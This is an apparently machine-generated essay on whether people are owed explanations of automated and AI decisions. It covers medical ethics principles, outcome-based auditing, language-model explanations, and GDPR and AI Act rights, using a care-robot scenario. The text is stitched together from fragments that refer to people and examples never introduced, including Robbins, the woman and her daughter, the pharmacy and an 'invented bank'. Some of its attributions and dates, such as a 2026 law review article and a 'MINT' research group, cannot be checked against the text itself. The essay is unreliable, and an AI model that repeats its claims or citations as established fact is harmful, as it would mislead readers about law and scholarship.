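- In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined the images separately. If either suspected cancer, the patient had further tests.
- An insurer's system pays the claims it scores highly. An employee assesses all the others without help from AI, so a person can explain every refusal.

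The care company could copy the insurer. Its model would approve visits for the 30 patients it now selects, and a nurse would decide about the other 70, including the ten on the cheapest plan. Each patient without a visit could then ask the nurse why. This would take a good deal of her time, and knowing that the model hadn't approved these cases might make her expect them to be less serious. But it would satisfy Robbins, because the nurse could explain her decisions without anyone having to explain the model.

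Luciano Floridi and colleagues proposed adding "explicability" to the four traditional principles of medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect patients' autonomy and be just. Critics answer that explicability isn't a principle itself because it matters only for serving the other four. Defenders accept that it serves the other four, but say doctors can't apply those principles to a system they don't understand.

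A well-known model for predicting deaths from pneumonia learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die. This was true in its data, but only because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit could have sent them home. The developers found this mistake but worried about similar ones they couldn't see. Whether or not explicability counts as a separate principle, a doctor who suspects such mistakes and uses the model anyway is taking a risk with her patients that she can't assess.

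Critics also accuse these defenders of a double standard, because doctors often can't explain their own hunches. One answer is that even if a doctor can't say why she acted as she did, an inquiry can work it out from her training, her hospital's guidelines and the habits of her profession. That is plausible for decisions that follow common practice, but less so for a hunch that no guideline supports.

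### Judging results instead of reasons

Taylor doubts that people have a right to explanation. They have one, she says, only if explanations would benefit them enough to justify the burden of providing them. She thinks a useful explanation has to name a factor without which the decision would have been different, and sometimes has to say why that factor counted.

She finds three difficulties. People may be unable to identify what determined a complicated system's decision. An automated system may not have the kind of reasons that people have. And a right to explanation would expose banks, hospitals and police forces that use automation to far more scrutiny than bank managers ever faced. She regards this as a heavy burden but not a decisive objection.

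She therefore recommends judging automated decisions by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich or promotes racist policies, people can object without knowing how it works. An auditor who compared the care company's visits across plans could demand a change on that basis alone.

Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg are also sceptical of a general right to an explanation in *No right to an explanation*. They accept that explanations sometimes serve important purposes but think such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, according to the research group MINT's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*.

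Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) argue in *Justifiability and AI* that people can trust a reliable system without an explanation if someone can justify how it distributes benefits and harms. In their example of a system that allocates donated organs, the most important thing is that the right people get the organs. If the system were perfectly transparent but gave patients with red sports cars a lower chance of an organ, people would trust it less once they understood it.

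Both proposals work better for groups than for individuals. Suppose the pharmacy's records wrongly show that a patient took yesterday's tablet. She has missed two doses, but the company's figures count her with 60 other patients who missed one dose and got no visit. The audit finds nothing wrong, and the company can justify its policy. But if the company tells her "our records show that you have missed one dose", she can correct the mistake the same afternoon. Taylor acknowledges that it is still unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect people's control over their own lives.

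### Systems that state their reasons in words

Most of these arguments concern systems that produce a score or a label. A language model can give the woman a plain-English explanation of why it alerted her daughter, and this ability affects some of the arguments more than others.

Robbins's objection is weaker for language models. People use them largely because they can't list every situation in advance, so they couldn't replace a model with a program even if they agreed about most of the values. His comparison with outsiders guessing at a committee's motives fits a model that answers "Why did you tell her?" afterwards. It fits less well when the model reasons before it acts, because editing o3's chain of thought changed what o3 did. The considerations a model states beforehand can therefore be part of how it decides, and people can judge them as they would judge a committee's.

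Babic and Cohen's complaint about sincerity still applies. A lapsed Canadian bill would have required companies to give "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction", and Babic and colleagues think it is far from clear that anyone could do this for a large language model. The evidence so far supports them on moral choices, because models' explanations of their answers to moral dilemmas barely helped anyone predict what the models would do next.

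A model that uses words also lets people argue back. If the robot says it told the daughter because she is her mother's carer, the woman can reply that her daughter isn't her carer. But the robot might give way only because the woman insisted, and it might give way to the daughter just as easily the next day. A promise from the robot is therefore a poor remedy unless someone at the company makes sure the robot keeps it.

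### Whether to build moral reasoners at all

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examine researchers' reasons for building machines that reason morally, such as preventing harm, earning public trust and making better moral decisions than people do. They find none of these reasons convincing. A machine has to be safe to prevent harm, for example, but engineers can often make it safe without any moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that companies shouldn't develop such machines for sale until someone gives better reasons. If no one builds machines that make moral choices, the question of whether they owe people an account of those choices doesn't arise.

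This is good advice for a robot that only gives reminders and calls a nurse. It is harder to follow with a language model that talks to patients all day, because people will tell it secrets and it will have to decide what to do with them. The manufacturer can still keep serious choices away from the model, for instance by not letting it contact relatives.

Avish Vijayaraghavan and Cosmin Badea take a middle position in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* (2023). They propose that each type of artificial moral agent should reach a minimum level of interpretability before people deploy it, so that its users can understand its reasoning and correct its errors. A care robot with a four-rule table could easily meet a demanding minimum, because anyone can read the table. A language model that decides for itself when to break a confidence would presumably have to meet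 a high minimum too, but nobody can yet read its decision procedure. A strict standard would keep the model out of that role, which is roughly what van Wynsberghe and Robbins want.

### What European law grants

When a company makes an important decision about someone solely by automated means, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets that person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

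A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the personal data. Handing over a complicated formula wouldn't be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the two sides' interests.

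The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that merely sounds plausible. But the Court also suggested it might be enough to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. The invented bank could do that by mentioning only income, so the ruling doesn't fully remove Babic and Cohen's worry.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also applies when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including some used for hiring, credit and access to public services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. If she asks, the organisation that used the system, rather than the machine, must give her a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's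 role and the main elements of the decision.

Article 86 of the Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Article 86 is separate from those duties and appears to have kept its original date. But it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so people may find it difficult to use before December 2027, when the rules for the listed systems take effect.

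Neither law was written with care robots in mind. If the company's model alone decides who gets a visit, the GDPR may well apply. If a nurse genuinely decides, the patient must rely on Article 86, and a private company's system for planning visits may not be on the list of systems that article covers. The woman whose secret got out might struggle to show that the alert was a "decision", but she can still use the GDPR to ask what data the company holds about her and who has received it.

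### What a person can do with the answer

An explanation gives people different options depending on what it contains. For a patient who got no visit, the possibilities might look like this:

| What the company tells her | What she can do |
|---|---|
| Its records show one missed dose, but she missed two | Have the record corrected and ask for a new decision |
| She didn't answer the robot's question about dizziness | Answer it |
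| She lives outside the area the nurses cover | Find another provider, or ask the council to pay for one |
| She is on the cheapest plan | Complain to a regulator, go to the newspapers or take legal advice |
| She has missed two doses, but the company visits only after three | Ask her doctor to dispute the rule |

Most of these need someone to respond. Correcting a record is useless if the company never reconsiders its decisions, and a patient who feels faint can't wait for a regulator to act. The company would have to give her the reason the same day, along with the phone number of a nurse authorised to send someone to her.
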